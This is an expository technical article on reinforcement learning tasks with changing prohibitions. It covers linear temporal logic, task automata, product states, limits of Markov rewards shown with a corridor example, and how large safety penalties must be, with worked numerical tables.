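# Agent tasks whose forbidden states change as subgoals are reached, and what this does to reward design

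## Tasks in which what is forbidden depends on what has been done

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. An agent's tasks often contain prohibitions, some of which change as it works. For example, a household robot may have to stay out of the storeroom until it has fetched a key from the porch, because opening the door without the key sets off an alarm. Once it has the key, it may go in, and may well have to go there next. Another robot, sent to collect a parcel from a muddy yard, may cross the living-room carpet on the way out, but not after it has been in the yard.

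In both tasks, the avoid set (the states forbidden at a given moment) depends on which subgoals the robot has already reached. Fetching the key lifts a prohibition, and visiting the yard imposes one. A robot in the hall therefore cannot tell from its position alone whether it may enter the storeroom.

Such tasks are common in robotics. In *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019) collected 245 mission requirements from the robotics literature and distilled them into 22 recurring patterns. One pattern covers prohibitions that are later lifted ("past avoidance"), one covers prohibitions imposed partway through ("future avoidance") and one covers prohibitions that hold throughout ("global avoidance"). An instruction can also imply a changing avoid set without mentioning a prohibition. Menghi and colleagues point out that if an engineer means "Visit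 the kitchen and the office in order" strictly, they have to add that the robot stays out of the office until it has been in the kitchen.

According to *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025), most methods for safe reinforcement learning assume the simpler case, in which what is forbidden never changes. A cliff edge, for example, is forbidden throughout a run.

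Prohibitions can also change for reasons unrelated to the agent. A car park closes at ten whether or not the robot has finished its errand. The control-theory paper *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* (2026) covers such cases by letting targets and constraints depend on the clock as well as on the state. A clock would not help the robot with the key, because the time does not determine whether it has been to the porch. Manganaris and colleagues use "time-varying" and "non-stationary" for constraints that change with the agent's progress, though a newcomer would take these words to mean drift.

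Some rules depend on both outside events and the agent's own actions. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse et al., 2026) includes a mine rover that, whenever its sensor detects gas, must keep out of a certain place until it has reached the exit. The gas comes and goes on its own, but the restriction ends only when the rover reaches the exit, so its controller has to keep a record of the alarm even after the gas has cleared.

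### Decision processes and labels

The standard model of these problems is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a distribution over start states. A policy gives, for each state, the probability of each action. An episode is one run of the agent from a start state to the end of the task or a time limit, and the sequence of states and actions along the way is its trajectory. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

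r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives after five steps counts for 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

The Markov assumption is that the next state and the reward depend on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The storeroom task strains this assumption because whether entering the storeroom is harmless or ruinous depends on something that happened earlier. For some tasks of this kind, no reward based on positions alone is adequate.

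A proposition is a yes-or-no fact about a state, such as "in the storeroom", and a labelling function L assigns to each state the set of propositions that hold in it. A trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, … therefore yields a sequence of labels L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂), …, and a formula is a condition on that sequence only. *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training agents to follow such formulas, assumes that L is known. This matters because if L wrongly labels a state as one where the robot holds a key, the formula will class a forbidden entry as permitted.

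### Eventually, always, until

Linear temporal logic, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking programs, adds operators about time to the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). The formula F p, "eventually p", holds if p is true now or at some later step. G p, "always p", holds if p is true now and at every later step. And p U q, "p until q", holds if q is true at some step and p is true at every step before it. The two household tasks then read:

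- key: (¬storeroom) U key
- parcel: F yard ∧ G(yard → G ¬carpet)

The parcel formula requires the robot to reach the yard at some point and to stay off the carpet from then on.

Menghi and colleagues mention a cleaning robot that avoids places it has already cleaned. Suppose an engineer writes this rule, on the model of the parcel task, as G(kitchen_clean → G ¬kitchen). Because "always" (G) includes the present step, the robot would break the rule the instant it finished cleaning, when it would still be in the kitchen. The engineer has to give the robot time to leave, for instance by letting the rule start only once it has left.

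The usual, strong version of "until" requires the second condition to hold eventually, so a robot that stays in the hall forever violates (¬storeroom) U key even though it never enters the storeroom. The weak version also holds if the first condition stays true forever, so it expresses only a prohibition, while the strong version adds a goal. *Certifying the LTL Formula p Until q in Hybrid Systems* (2021) defines both. Writers of specifications do not agree on which to use. Schön and colleagues use the strong version for their "avoid until" pattern and note that the corresponding pattern in a 1999 collection by Dwyer and colleagues uses the weak one.

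Definitions also differ on whether p must still hold at the step when q becomes true. Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions for Temporal Logic*, require p only at the steps before that one, as do Guo and colleagues. *Uncertainty Removal in Verification of Nonlinear Systems against Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) uses a closed interval, so p must hold at that step too, as does the reach-avoid objective in *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions*. Suppose the key hangs just inside the storeroom door, so that the robot enters the storeroom and gets the key at the same step. The robot succeeds under the first definition but fails under the second, which no other behaviour could have satisfied. The definitions agree if the key is in the porch.

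A formula can contain an "until" without the avoid set changing in any way the agent could exploit. In *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), agents have to reach a goal cell in a grid and never step on a bomb (G ¬bomb ∧ F goal). Episodes stop at the goal and the goal is not a bomb, so, as the paper notes, (¬bomb) U goal would serve equally well. This second formula lifts the prohibition at the goal, but the episode also ends there, so the avoid set stays fixed for as long as the agent can act.

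### Reading the avoid set off an automaton

A formula classifies whole trajectories, but an agent has to know at each step what is forbidden now. An automaton connects the two. It has finitely many states, takes in one label per step and changes state accordingly. Its current state is the stage of the task, which records only the progress that matters. Three stages are enough for "not a until b".

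| Current stage | Neither a nor b | a only | b only | a and b together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | waiting | failed | done | done |
| done | done | done | done | done |
| failed | failed | failed | failed | failed |

The episode begins in "waiting", and a trajectory satisfies the formula if it reaches "done", the accepting stage. (For formulas about endless behaviour, such as patrolling, Guo and colleagues use Büchi automata, in which a run has to visit an accepting state infinitely often.) "Failed" is a failure state because no sequence of labels leads from it to acceptance. The disagreement about the arrival step affects only the last cell in the table's "waiting" row, where a definition that counts the arrival step puts "failed".

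Manganaris and colleagues describe how to extract the avoid set. They first find the dead ends, the automaton states from which no path leads to an accepting state. For every other stage, they then find the labels that lead to a dead end in a single step. Any environment state with such a label belongs to that stage's avoid set, and the agent has to maintain the negation of those labels throughout the stage.

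For the key task, the recipe gives "storeroom without key" in the waiting stage and nothing in the done stage. Lifting a prohibition means only that the task moves from a stage where the storeroom label leads to failure to one where it does not.

The parcel task also has three stages, "before the yard", "after the yard" and "failed", but the order of its avoid sets is reversed. Nothing is forbidden before the robot reaches the yard (assuming that no spot is both yard and carpet), and the carpet is forbidden afterwards. Once the robot with the key reaches its accepting stage, "done", it can no longer fail, whereas the parcel robot enters its accepting stage on reaching the yard and can still fail at any step until the episode ends.

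Stages need not run in one direction. Schön and colleagues translate an instruction under which a robot that has been at street 5 must keep out of parking lot 2 until it gets to house 4:

G(street_5 → (¬parking_lot_2 U house_4))

Here, each time the robot visits street 5, it must stay out of the parking lot until it visits house 4. The automaton alternates between a free stage and a bound stage, in which the prohibition holds, and moves from the bound stage to failure if the robot enters the parking lot. Because the "until" is strong, staying in the bound stage forever is also a violation.

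The recipe identifies only immediate violations of the rule. A drone drifting towards a closed zone too fast to stop is not yet in the avoid set, although it is certain to enter the zone. Guo and colleagues address this by having the agent also learn which states still allow it to reach the current subgoal safely.

### States that include the stage

A product state is a pair of environment state and stage. Suppose a robot starts in the hall of a flat, and a porch and a storeroom both open off the hall. The key is in the porch, so "key" holds there, and "storeroom" holds in the storeroom. Three places and three stages make nine pairs, but only seven can occur. The pairs (porch, waiting) and (storeroom, waiting) are impossible because arriving at either place immediately ends the waiting stage.

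The action "go into the storeroom" leads from (hall, waiting) to (storeroom, failed), but from (hall, done) to (storeroom, done). The same action in the same place therefore fails the task in one stage but not in the other. The Markov assumption holds again for pairs of place and stage, because the stage records the only part of the history that matters. A reward can now differ between the two entries, and a policy can send the robot from the hall to the porch in one stage and to the storeroom in the other.

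Manganaris and colleagues update the stage with the label of the state the agent enters, as in the flat example above. The product that Guo and colleagues define uses the label of the state the agent leaves, so the stage lags by one step. Including the stage also increases the number of states to consider, because the number of pairs is the number of environment states times the number of stages. The pairs don't all have to be written down, though, because, as Guo and colleagues remark, it is enough in practice to keep track of the current stage and update it with each observed label.

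Temporal logic also has a graded measure called robustness. The robustness of a trajectory is a real number that is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula, negative if it violates it, and further from zero the wider the margin. To compute it, one gives every proposition a number, such as a distance in metres, and replaces "and" and "always" with a minimum, "or" and "eventually" with a maximum, and "not" with a change of sign. If the robot stays at least 0.4 metres from the storeroom until it gets the key, coming as close as 0.4 metres, and gets at most 0.1 metres inside the required range of the key, the robustness of (¬storeroom) U key is 0.1, the smaller of the two margins.

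### Formula or penalty?

All this is a fair amount of machinery, and the usual alternative is much simpler. A scalar penalty is a negative number that the designer adds to the reward whenever the agent enters a forbidden state. (In a related approach, the constrained decision process, the designer keeps such costs in a separate account with a limit.)

*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example in which penalties fail. The agent chooses between a short cut and a gamble. The short cut passes through a bad state for one step and then always leads to the goal. The gamble leads to the goal without entering a bad state with probability 1 − p, and traps the agent in a bad state forever with probability p. If the task is (¬bad) U goal, the short cut always violates the formula, so the gamble is better for every p below 1.

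A designer could replace the formula with a reward of 1 for the goal and a penalty of size r for each step in a bad state, with γ = 0.8. The gamble then has the higher return only if r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p, where the factor 5 is 1/(1 − γ), the discounted number of penalties that the trapped agent receives. When p is 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 is enough. The required penalty grows without limit as p approaches 0.2, and from 0.2 on, for example at p = 0.3, no penalty is large enough. The mismatch arises because the reward depends on how long the agent stays in a bad state, while the task depends only on whether it ever enters one. This problem occurs even when the avoid set is fixed.

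Littman and colleagues attribute the formula's success to the memory it adds. Once the state records whether the agent has already met a bad state, the penalty can apply only to the first encounter. This explanation is convincing for their example, but it weakens the case for logic. If memory alone explains the success, then a penalty on product states, applied once when the agent enters the failure state, should work as well as the formula, and the logic is only a convenient notation for the memory.

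Guo and colleagues write that most existing methods for learning from such specifications give a positive reward for success and a negative one at the end of an unsuccessful episode. They argue that this does not achieve safety, especially when the goal and the prohibition conflict. On that view, the avoid set should be a hard limit on what the agent may do rather than another term in the reward. Each case therefore raises the question of what a formula provides that a penalty with the same memory does not.

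## A corridor task that no reward on positions can express

Four cells in a row are enough to show the problem. Cell 0 holds a key, the robot starts in cell 1, cell 2 has a wet floor, and cell 3 is the exit, where the episode ends. On each move the robot goes one cell left or right (from cell 0 it can only go right). It has to stay off the wet floor until it has the key, and then leave:

(¬wet U key) ∧ F exit

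The shortest correct path is 1-0-1-2-3, and every other correct path adds detours to it. The robot has to go left the first time it is in cell 1 and right on some later visit. Moving from cell 1 to cell 2 is therefore forbidden at first and required later.

Suppose the designer rewards positions, so that the reward for each move depends only on the cell the robot leaves and the cell it enters. The move from 1 to 2 then earns the same reward both times. No choice of rewards makes the correct path the best one.

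### Why every choice of numbers fails

A policy is stationary if it treats a state the same way on every visit. A discounted decision process with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that is stationary and takes one fixed action in each state. In cell 1, such a policy always goes left or always goes right. If it goes left, the robot shuttles between cells 0 and 1 and never exits. If it goes right, the robot is on the wet floor without the key after one move. So whatever the reward, at least one optimal policy fails the task.

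Left and right could also be equally good in cell 1. A robot that remembers its first visit, and goes left the first time and right the second, can then be optimal. But the robot that walks straight across the wet floor earns the same reward, so the reward gives an agent no reason to prefer success to the violation.

A short calculation makes the same point without the theorem. Let D be the return of walking straight to the exit (1-2-3), and let S be the return of shuttling forever. The correct path consists of one round of shuttling, which is worth (1 − γ²)S, followed by the straight walk two steps late, which is worth γ²D. Its return C is therefore

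C = (1 − γ²)S + γ²D

This is a weighted average of the returns of the two failures, so it cannot exceed both of them. With γ = 0.9, the weights are 0.19 and 0.81. The table gives the returns for a few plausible designs, all with a reward of 10 for reaching the exit.

| Penalty for entering the wet cell | Bonus for entering the key cell | Correct path | Straight to the exit | Shuttling forever | Best of the three |
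|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 3.24 | 4 | 0 | straight to the exit |
| 12 | 0 | −2.43 | −3 | 0 | shuttling |
| 5 | 1 | 4.24 | 4 | 5.26 | shuttling |
| 5 | 0.76 | 4 | 4 | 4 | all equal |

The robot receives the bonus every time it enters the key cell, so it can accumulate a large reward by shuttling in and out. A reward on positions cannot limit the bonus to the first visit because it has no record of earlier visits.

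Allowing random actions does not solve the problem either. A robot that goes left from cell 1 with probability 0.99 on every visit gets the key first in 99% of episodes and eventually leaves with probability 1, after 99 trips to the key cell on average. So a policy without memory can come close to doing the task, though slowly. But its return is again a weighted average of S and D, so no reward on positions can give it a higher return than both failures.

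Counting violations separately from rewards, as a constrained decision process does, doesn't help either. Consider a lottery in which the robot shuttles forever with probability 0.19 and walks straight over the wet floor with probability 0.81. The expected discounted count of each move is the same for the lottery as for the correct path. Any expected discounted total of rewards or costs on moves is therefore also the same, so no limit on such a total can allow the correct path and rule out the lottery.

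The proof depends on the episode having no time limit. Suppose that it ends after four moves, with a reward of 1 for entering the key cell and 2 for the exit. At γ = 0.9 the correct path is worth the most, at 2.46, compared with 1.80 for the straight walk and 1.81 for shuttling. A robot that can see the clock goes left from cell 1 with four moves remaining and right with two. The clock stands in for a memory of the key, but unreliably. If the wheels slip during the first two moves, the robot is still in cell 1 without the key when two moves remain. Crossing the wet floor to the exit is then worth 1.8 and fetching the key is worth 1, so the robot breaks the rule.

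### General results, and what they mean by a task

Results more general than the corridor example depend on what counts as a task and what it takes for a reward to express one. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three definitions of a task, using Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. The first is a set of acceptable policies, which a reward expresses if all of them are optimal from the start state and every other policy is worse. The second is an ordering of policies from better to worse, which the expected returns have to reproduce. The third is an ordering of trajectories of some fixed length.

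For each definition, Abel and colleagues found an environment and a task that no Markov reward expresses. In one example, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction. The four acceptable policies are "always left", "always right", "always up" and "always down", and no Markov reward makes those four better than all the rest.

The reason is easier to see in a smaller example, where an agent passes through two states and should use each of its two actions, a and b, once. The good trajectories are ab and ba, and the bad ones are aa and bb. Together, the two good trajectories take each action once in each state, and so do the two bad ones. The two pairs therefore have the same total return whatever the rewards are, so the good trajectories cannot both have higher returns than both bad ones. Abel and colleagues point out that changing the discount factor or the transitions does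 not help.

Such failures also occur in randomly generated tasks. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each setting. In nearly all settings some sets were inexpressible, and the share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The test is a linear program that finds a suitable reward in polynomial time or establishes that none exists, but it needs a complete description of the environment. Abel and colleagues also show that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward expresses it in all of them.

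The corridor does not quite fit any of the three definitions. The first two use deterministic policies without memory, and no such policy can do the corridor task, so the set of acceptable policies would be empty, which the definition excludes. The third uses trajectories of a fixed, finite length, and at length four the reward with the time limit ranks the correct path first. The general theorem and the corridor proof are therefore separate results, although both rely on the fact that a Markov reward for a move does not depend on earlier moves.

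Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, start from a much less demanding definition, in which a task is one desired policy and a reward expresses the task if that policy is optimal. Any stationary, deterministic policy meets this definition, so they set it aside as too easy to satisfy. The corridor task fails to meet even this definition because its correct policy is not stationary.

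Their own definition is an ordering of all policies, including random ones. They argue that training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so a reward must also correctly rank the imperfect policies that training might produce. They use this stricter definition to examine three classes of task.

In multi-objective tasks the agent has several rewards and a rule for combining them. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the resulting ranking of policies only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. A rule such as "reach this level of safety first, then deliver as many parcels as possible" is not a weighted sum, so outside degenerate cases no penalty on unsafe states gives the same ranking, though a penalty may still give the same best policy. They also cite Shuwa Miura's 2022 result that constrained decision processes can separate acceptable from unacceptable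 policies in cases where a single reward cannot. The corridor lottery shows that constrained decision processes also have limits when their costs are attached to positions.

In a risk-sensitive task, the designer might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this preference by applying a concave function to the payoff, so that each further unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate show that for γ of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can have returns that equal such a function of another Markov reward's returns. If two rewards rank all conceivable trajectories alike, the returns of one are the returns of the other, rescaled and shifted. They offer an intuition similar to the corridor example: whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already collected, but an optimal policy for a Markov reward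 never has to depend on that amount.

Modal tasks concern what the agent could do, as in "you should always be able to return to the start state". A designer who knows the environment can express this instruction as a reward by listing the states from which return is possible. But no single reward expresses such an instruction in every environment, unless the instruction does not really depend on the environment. Linear temporal logic would not help because, as Skalse and Abate remark, its formulas concern only what happens along a trajectory. A formula with "until" can forbid a robot to enter a room but cannot require that it keep a way out.

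### Rewarding histories

The remedy for the corridor, attaching rewards to histories, is older than these theorems. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) proposed it in *Rewarding Behaviors*, using the example of an agent that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if someone had asked for it. Whether a delivery deserves the reward depends on what happened earlier. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes how a similar coffee robot, without history-based rewards, can fail in the same two ways as the corridor agent. Depending on how frequent the requests are and how much the coffee costs to make, the robot may learn to make coffee always or never, whatever the user asks for.

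Bacchus and colleagues write the rewards in a temporal logic that looks backwards. It has operators for "previously" (at the last step), "once" (at some point up to now), "always in the past" and "since". The designer pairs a formula with a number, and the agent receives the number at every step at which the formula is true of the history so far. They chose the past because an agent should earn a reward for what has actually happened. With O for "once", a formula for the corridor is

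exit ∧ ¬O(wet ∧ ¬O key)

The reward condition is true when the robot is at the exit and never stepped on the wet floor before visiting the key cell. A robot that takes the route 1-2-3 gets no reward at the exit, while one that takes 1-0-1-2-3 gets the full reward.

Bacchus and colleagues list several small changes to a formula that change the incentive. Rewarding a goal G at every step where it holds gives the agent a reason to stay there. The formula G ∧ ¬(previously O G) rewards only the first arrival, and O G rewards every step from the first arrival on. A "since" formula can limit the reward to the first time G holds after a command C is given.

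Standard planning methods cannot use such rewards directly, because they compute the value of a state, and the state does not include the history. Bacchus and colleagues therefore add the relevant history to the state. Their algorithm first works out which facts about the past could affect a later reward. It uses "regression", which takes a formula and the current state and computes what must have been true one step earlier for the formula to be true now. The algorithm then labels each state with which of those facts hold, and follows the possible moves from the starting states, creating only the combinations of state and label that can occur. The reward then depends only on the labelled state, and they prove that an optimal policy for the new problem is also optimal for the original one.

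These labelled states serve the same purpose as product states. Cell 1 with the key and cell 1 without it are now different states, so the correct path is no longer an average of the two failures, and an ordinary stationary policy can follow it.

The conversion can multiply the number of states by up to 2^L, where L is the number of subformulas in the reward formulas. Some of that growth is unavoidable. Rewarding the agent for something that was true exactly n steps ago requires remembering whether it was true at each of the last n steps, which takes 2ⁿ labels, or 1,024 for ten steps. The corridor task needs far fewer labels because they only have to record whether the robot has the key and whether it has already broken the rule.

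### What the enlarged state concedes

A fair objection is that the corridor proof uses a badly chosen state, since a Markov reward can express the task once the state includes the key. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* says more generally that adding the right information to the state makes the model Markov again, and that this is always possible except in "pathological cases".

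The reply is correct, and it does not contradict the theorems. Abel and colleagues assume that the designer receives an environment whose states are already fixed. When they consider history-dependent rewards, they ask whether the state space would also have to change. They also doubt that rewards on arbitrary histories are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length. An agent that treated every history as a separate state would hardly ever encounter the same state twice, so it could learn little from experience.

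But the reply implies that the reward alone does not specify the task. Before any reward value can help, somebody has to realise that the key matters, arrange for the robot to detect it, and decide what the robot should remember. A formula can supply this part of the work, since an algorithm can derive the memory from it. The earlier methods that *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* describes derived the memory offline. Once the memory is in the state, a penalty can use it too, as in the short-cut example of Littman and colleagues, so the corridor is an argument only against rewards on positions alone.

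### A fixed avoid set can need memory too

An agent can need memory even when the avoid set never changes, if the safety requirement is a limit on probability. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach—Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) shows this for an agent that should maximise the probability of reaching a goal set before it enters the avoid set, while keeping the probability of ever entering the avoid set below a limit. Both sets are absorbing, so the agent stays in whichever it enters first.

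The example has three states: a start, a goal and a hazard. At the start, the agent can wait, which changes nothing, or try to move. If it tries, it stays where it is with probability 0.9. When it does move, it lands in the hazard with probability β and at the goal with probability 1 − β. Let β be 0.1, and let the limit on the probability of entering the hazard be 0.09.

A stationary policy tries with the same probability at every step. If that probability is above zero, the agent will eventually leave the start, and it then ends in the hazard with probability 0.1, which is over the limit. The only stationary policy within the limit waits forever and never reaches the goal.

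Now suppose the agent makes a single random choice at the beginning. With probability 0.9 it keeps trying until it leaves the start, and with probability 0.1 it waits forever. It enters the hazard with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which is exactly the limit, and reaches the goal with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Choosing a smaller β, and setting the limit to match, can bring the advantage arbitrarily close to 1.

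The agent has to remember one bit, the result of the draw. Unlike the memory in the corridor, this bit records only the agent's own earlier choice, not anything about the environment or progress on the task. A task automaton for (¬hazard) U goal does not record the draw. While the agent is at the start, the automaton is always in its waiting stage, so pairing states with stages gives the agent no new information there. Omidi and colleagues note that whether a policy counts as stationary depends on what the state includes, and this policy would also be stationary if the state included the draw. The product state is therefore enough to tell whether an episode satisfied the rule, but not always enough to choose the best action under a limit on how often episodes may violate it.

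Omidi and colleagues prove that one such bit is always enough for problems of this form. They solve a linear program and derive two stationary policies from its solution. The agent follows the first policy until a random switch, then follows the second.

The gains were smaller in a less contrived test, in which a ship crosses a windy river to a port and must avoid an island and the banks. The ship can also anchor permanently in a patch of shallow water. When the required probability of staying safe was 0.9322, the policy with the switch reached the port with probability 0.160, against 0.138 for a stationary policy built from the same solution. This relative gain of about 16% was the largest among the twelve reported safety levels, and there was no gain at three of them. The stationary policy is not necessarily the best one, and both probabilities come from a grid approximation of the river.

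## The same corridor with memory: how large must the penalty be?

Once the corridor robot's state includes the stage of the task, a reward can treat the early and the late move from cell 1 to cell 2 differently. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe one way to write such a reward, the reward machine. It is a task automaton that also pays a reward on each transition. With a penalty of size p for entering the wet cell too early, the corridor machine looks like this:

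| Stage | Cell the robot enters | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | key | has key | 0 |
| waiting | wet | failed | −p |
| has key | exit | end | 1 |
| failed | exit | end | 1 |

Every other move leaves the stage unchanged and earns nothing. *Reward Machines* also covers a fuller version in which each stage has its own reward function, so a designer can also penalize energy use at every step. A machine with one state can express any Markov reward, and more states add memory. That memory is finite, so no reward machine can keep an unlimited count of visits to a cell.

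With γ = 0.9, the correct path 1-0-1-2-3 earns its reward on the fourth move, which is worth 0.9³ = 0.729. Walking straight to the exit incurs the penalty p on the first move and earns 1 on the second, so it is worth 0.9 − p. The correct path is better if p exceeds 0.171, whereas no number worked when rewards depended on position alone.

If the key is instead ten cells to the left of the start, the correct path takes 22 moves and is worth 0.9²¹, or about 0.109, and p has to exceed 0.79. The rule and its automaton are unchanged, but the required penalty is more than four times as large. A designer who chose a penalty of 0.5 for the first corridor would get a robot that breaks the rule in the second.

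In this example p never has to exceed 0.9, because the agent cannot earn more than that by taking the short cut. If the designer penalizes each step instead of discounting, the required penalty has no such ceiling. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets the penalty for a bad step as a multiple of the ordinary step penalty. In a deterministic environment, the multiple is the number of extra steps the agent should accept to avoid the bad region, which is about 20 for the distant key. An agent that is still learning does not know the detour's length, so the paper suggests estimating the multiple from experience, choosing a very large number or using a rule of thumb.

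The designer can also avoid the calculation by changing the last row of the table. If the exit gives no reward in the failed stage, or if the episode ends when the robot breaks the rule, the short cut is worth −p and the correct path is better even with p = 0. But this works only if the robot's moves always succeed.

### Slips

Suppose the robot can reach its goal by two routes. The short one runs along the edge of a forbidden area, and with probability q the robot slips into it just before the goal. The long one takes ten more steps and carries no risk. A slip ends the episode, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and γ is 0.99. Ignoring the discount on the steps both routes share, the short route is worth 1 − q and the long one 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. The short route is therefore better whenever q is below about 9.6%, even though a slip forfeits the entire reward. With γ = 0.9, this threshold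 rises to about 65%.

A penalty of p for slipping lowers the value of the short route to (1 − q) − qp, so the highest risk worth taking is 0.0956/(1 + p). To lower that limit to 0.1%, the designer needs a penalty of about 94.6.

Elsewhere, the same robot's only route may cross a place where it slips with probability 2%. At p = 94.6, crossing is worth 0.98 − 0.02 × 94.6 = −0.91, while staying at home is worth 0, so the robot never sets out. In general, it sets out only if the risk of slipping is below 1/(1 + p).

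| Penalty p | Highest risk worth taking to save ten steps | Highest unavoidable risk at which the robot sets out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% | just under 100% |
| 10 | 0.87% | 9.1% |
| 49 | 0.19% | 2.0% |
| 94.6 | 0.10% | 1.05% |

The figures in the middle column are always 9.6% of those on the right, so a single penalty cannot make the robot accept a 2% risk when it has no choice and at most a 0.1% risk when it could walk round.

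This matters for tasks with several stages. Suppose the robot must first make the crossing, with its unavoidable 2% risk, to reach the key, and must then choose, under a different prohibition, between a short route with a 0.1% risk and a safe long route. The first stage needs a penalty below 49 and the second needs one above 94.6. Because the product state includes the stage, the designer can set a different penalty for each, say 10 and 95. The robot then takes the long route in the second stage, for a value of 0.904, and the value of setting out is 0.98 × 0.904 − 0.02 × 10, or about 0.69.

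Each of the two penalties must be set separately, and the right size depends on how much of the task remains. If the robot still has 100 steps to go after the short route, the remaining reward is worth only 0.366. The robot then gains less by hurrying, so a penalty of 34.6 is enough to bring the tolerated risk down to 0.1%. The same penalty is therefore stricter early in a task than late. A penalty per stage does not help either if the unavoidable crossing and the short cut fall within the same stage.

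### When a finite penalty is enough

Penalties have a stronger theoretical defence than these examples suggest. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) ask when an agent that is only penalised for failing would behave the same way as the controller that earns the highest return among all those that never fail. Their main tool is the viability kernel, the set of states from which the system can avoid failure forever. The drone that is moving too fast to stop before a closed zone is already outside the kernel.

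They prove that a large enough finite penalty always works if the dynamics are deterministic and every state outside the kernel leads to failure within some fixed time. For every penalty above some threshold, every optimal controller of the penalised problem is safe and earns as much reward as any safe controller can. Inside the kernel, a safe controller never incurs the penalty, so the penalty's size has no effect there. Outside the kernel, failure is certain, so raising the penalty lowers the value of every state there until leaving the kernel is worse than any action that stays within it.

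The threshold can be very high because the agent discounts a penalty that arrives late. In an example from Massiani and colleagues, a robot on a shelf loses 1 unit of reward per unit of time until it reaches the far end. If it drives off the edge, it gains 1 per unit of time while it falls, and then it breaks. With the shelf length, speed and discounting in their plots, the penalty for breaking must exceed 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time, and about 295 if it lasts five. They conclude that when one doomed state leads to another, penalising the earlier one is better.

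Other rewards in the task also raise the threshold. A simulated satellite has to hold a certain orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range. If it receives 1 at the target and nothing elsewhere, any penalty above zero is enough. If it receives 1 whenever it is near the right height, whatever its speed, it can collect rewards on its way to a crash, and the penalty has to reach 111. If the reward function instead penalizes high speed and thruster use, with no reward for the target, the penalty for failure has to reach 136. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) gives a similar bound for an agent that receives a penalty C at every step after it fails. With ordinary rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, C has to exceed 0.11 if failure follows within one step of the fatal action, and 1.87 if failure can take ten steps.

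The product of an environment and an automaton is a decision process with a failure set, so the theorem also covers changing prohibitions. In the deterministic corridor, where a violation can end the episode immediately and earns nothing, the theorem and the direct calculation both show that any penalty above zero is enough.

The theorem describes exact optimal controllers, which a learning agent seldom finds. Massiani and colleagues expect very large penalties to cause poor exploration and numerical trouble, and they leave open whether a finite penalty guarantees safety when a neural network represents the values. Experiments suggest that penalty size matters a good deal in practice. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested several penalty weights in two environments. The agent committed many violations with weights of 0 and 0.1, and failed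 to learn the task with a weight of 10. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), a simulated running robot received a penalty whenever a safety controller had to step in. Larger penalties made the robot safer but lowered its return.

*ROSARL* (2023) also reports that too small a penalty leads to unsafe behaviour and too large a penalty slows learning. It proposes an algorithm that estimates a suitable penalty during training. Setting the penalty by hand is still common. The comparison agents in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use penalties of 1 and 1,000, with no values in between.

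### Limits on risk

The robot that stays at home because of a 2% chance of slipping is consistent with the theorem. Staying at home is the only way to rule out a slip, so it is the right answer to the problem that Massiani and colleagues pose. A designer who wants the robot to go has to pose a different problem, one that allows some risk.

The usual way to allow risk is a constrained decision process, in which the agent has to maximise the expected total reward J_R while keeping the expected total cost J_C at or below a limit d. If entering the failed stage costs 1 and nothing else has a cost, the undiscounted J_C is the probability of breaking the rule. Many algorithms combine the two totals in a Lagrangian:

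L = J_R − λ(J_C − d)

The multiplier λ is a nonnegative number. The algorithm raises it while the cost is over the limit and lowers it while the cost is under. For any fixed λ, the agent faces an ordinary decision process with a penalty of size λ, so the multiplier is a scalar penalty that the algorithm tunes.

This saves the designer from guessing p, but a limit on the total does not control where the agent takes its risks. In the two-stage task with d set at 2%, crossing to the key and then taking the long route uses up the limit exactly and gives a return of 0.98 × 0.904 = 0.886. The robot can do better by staying at home in 4.7% of episodes and taking the risky short route in the rest, which gives a return of 0.933 at the same 2% risk. The short route adds little risk for the time it saves, and staying at home in some episodes offsets that added risk.

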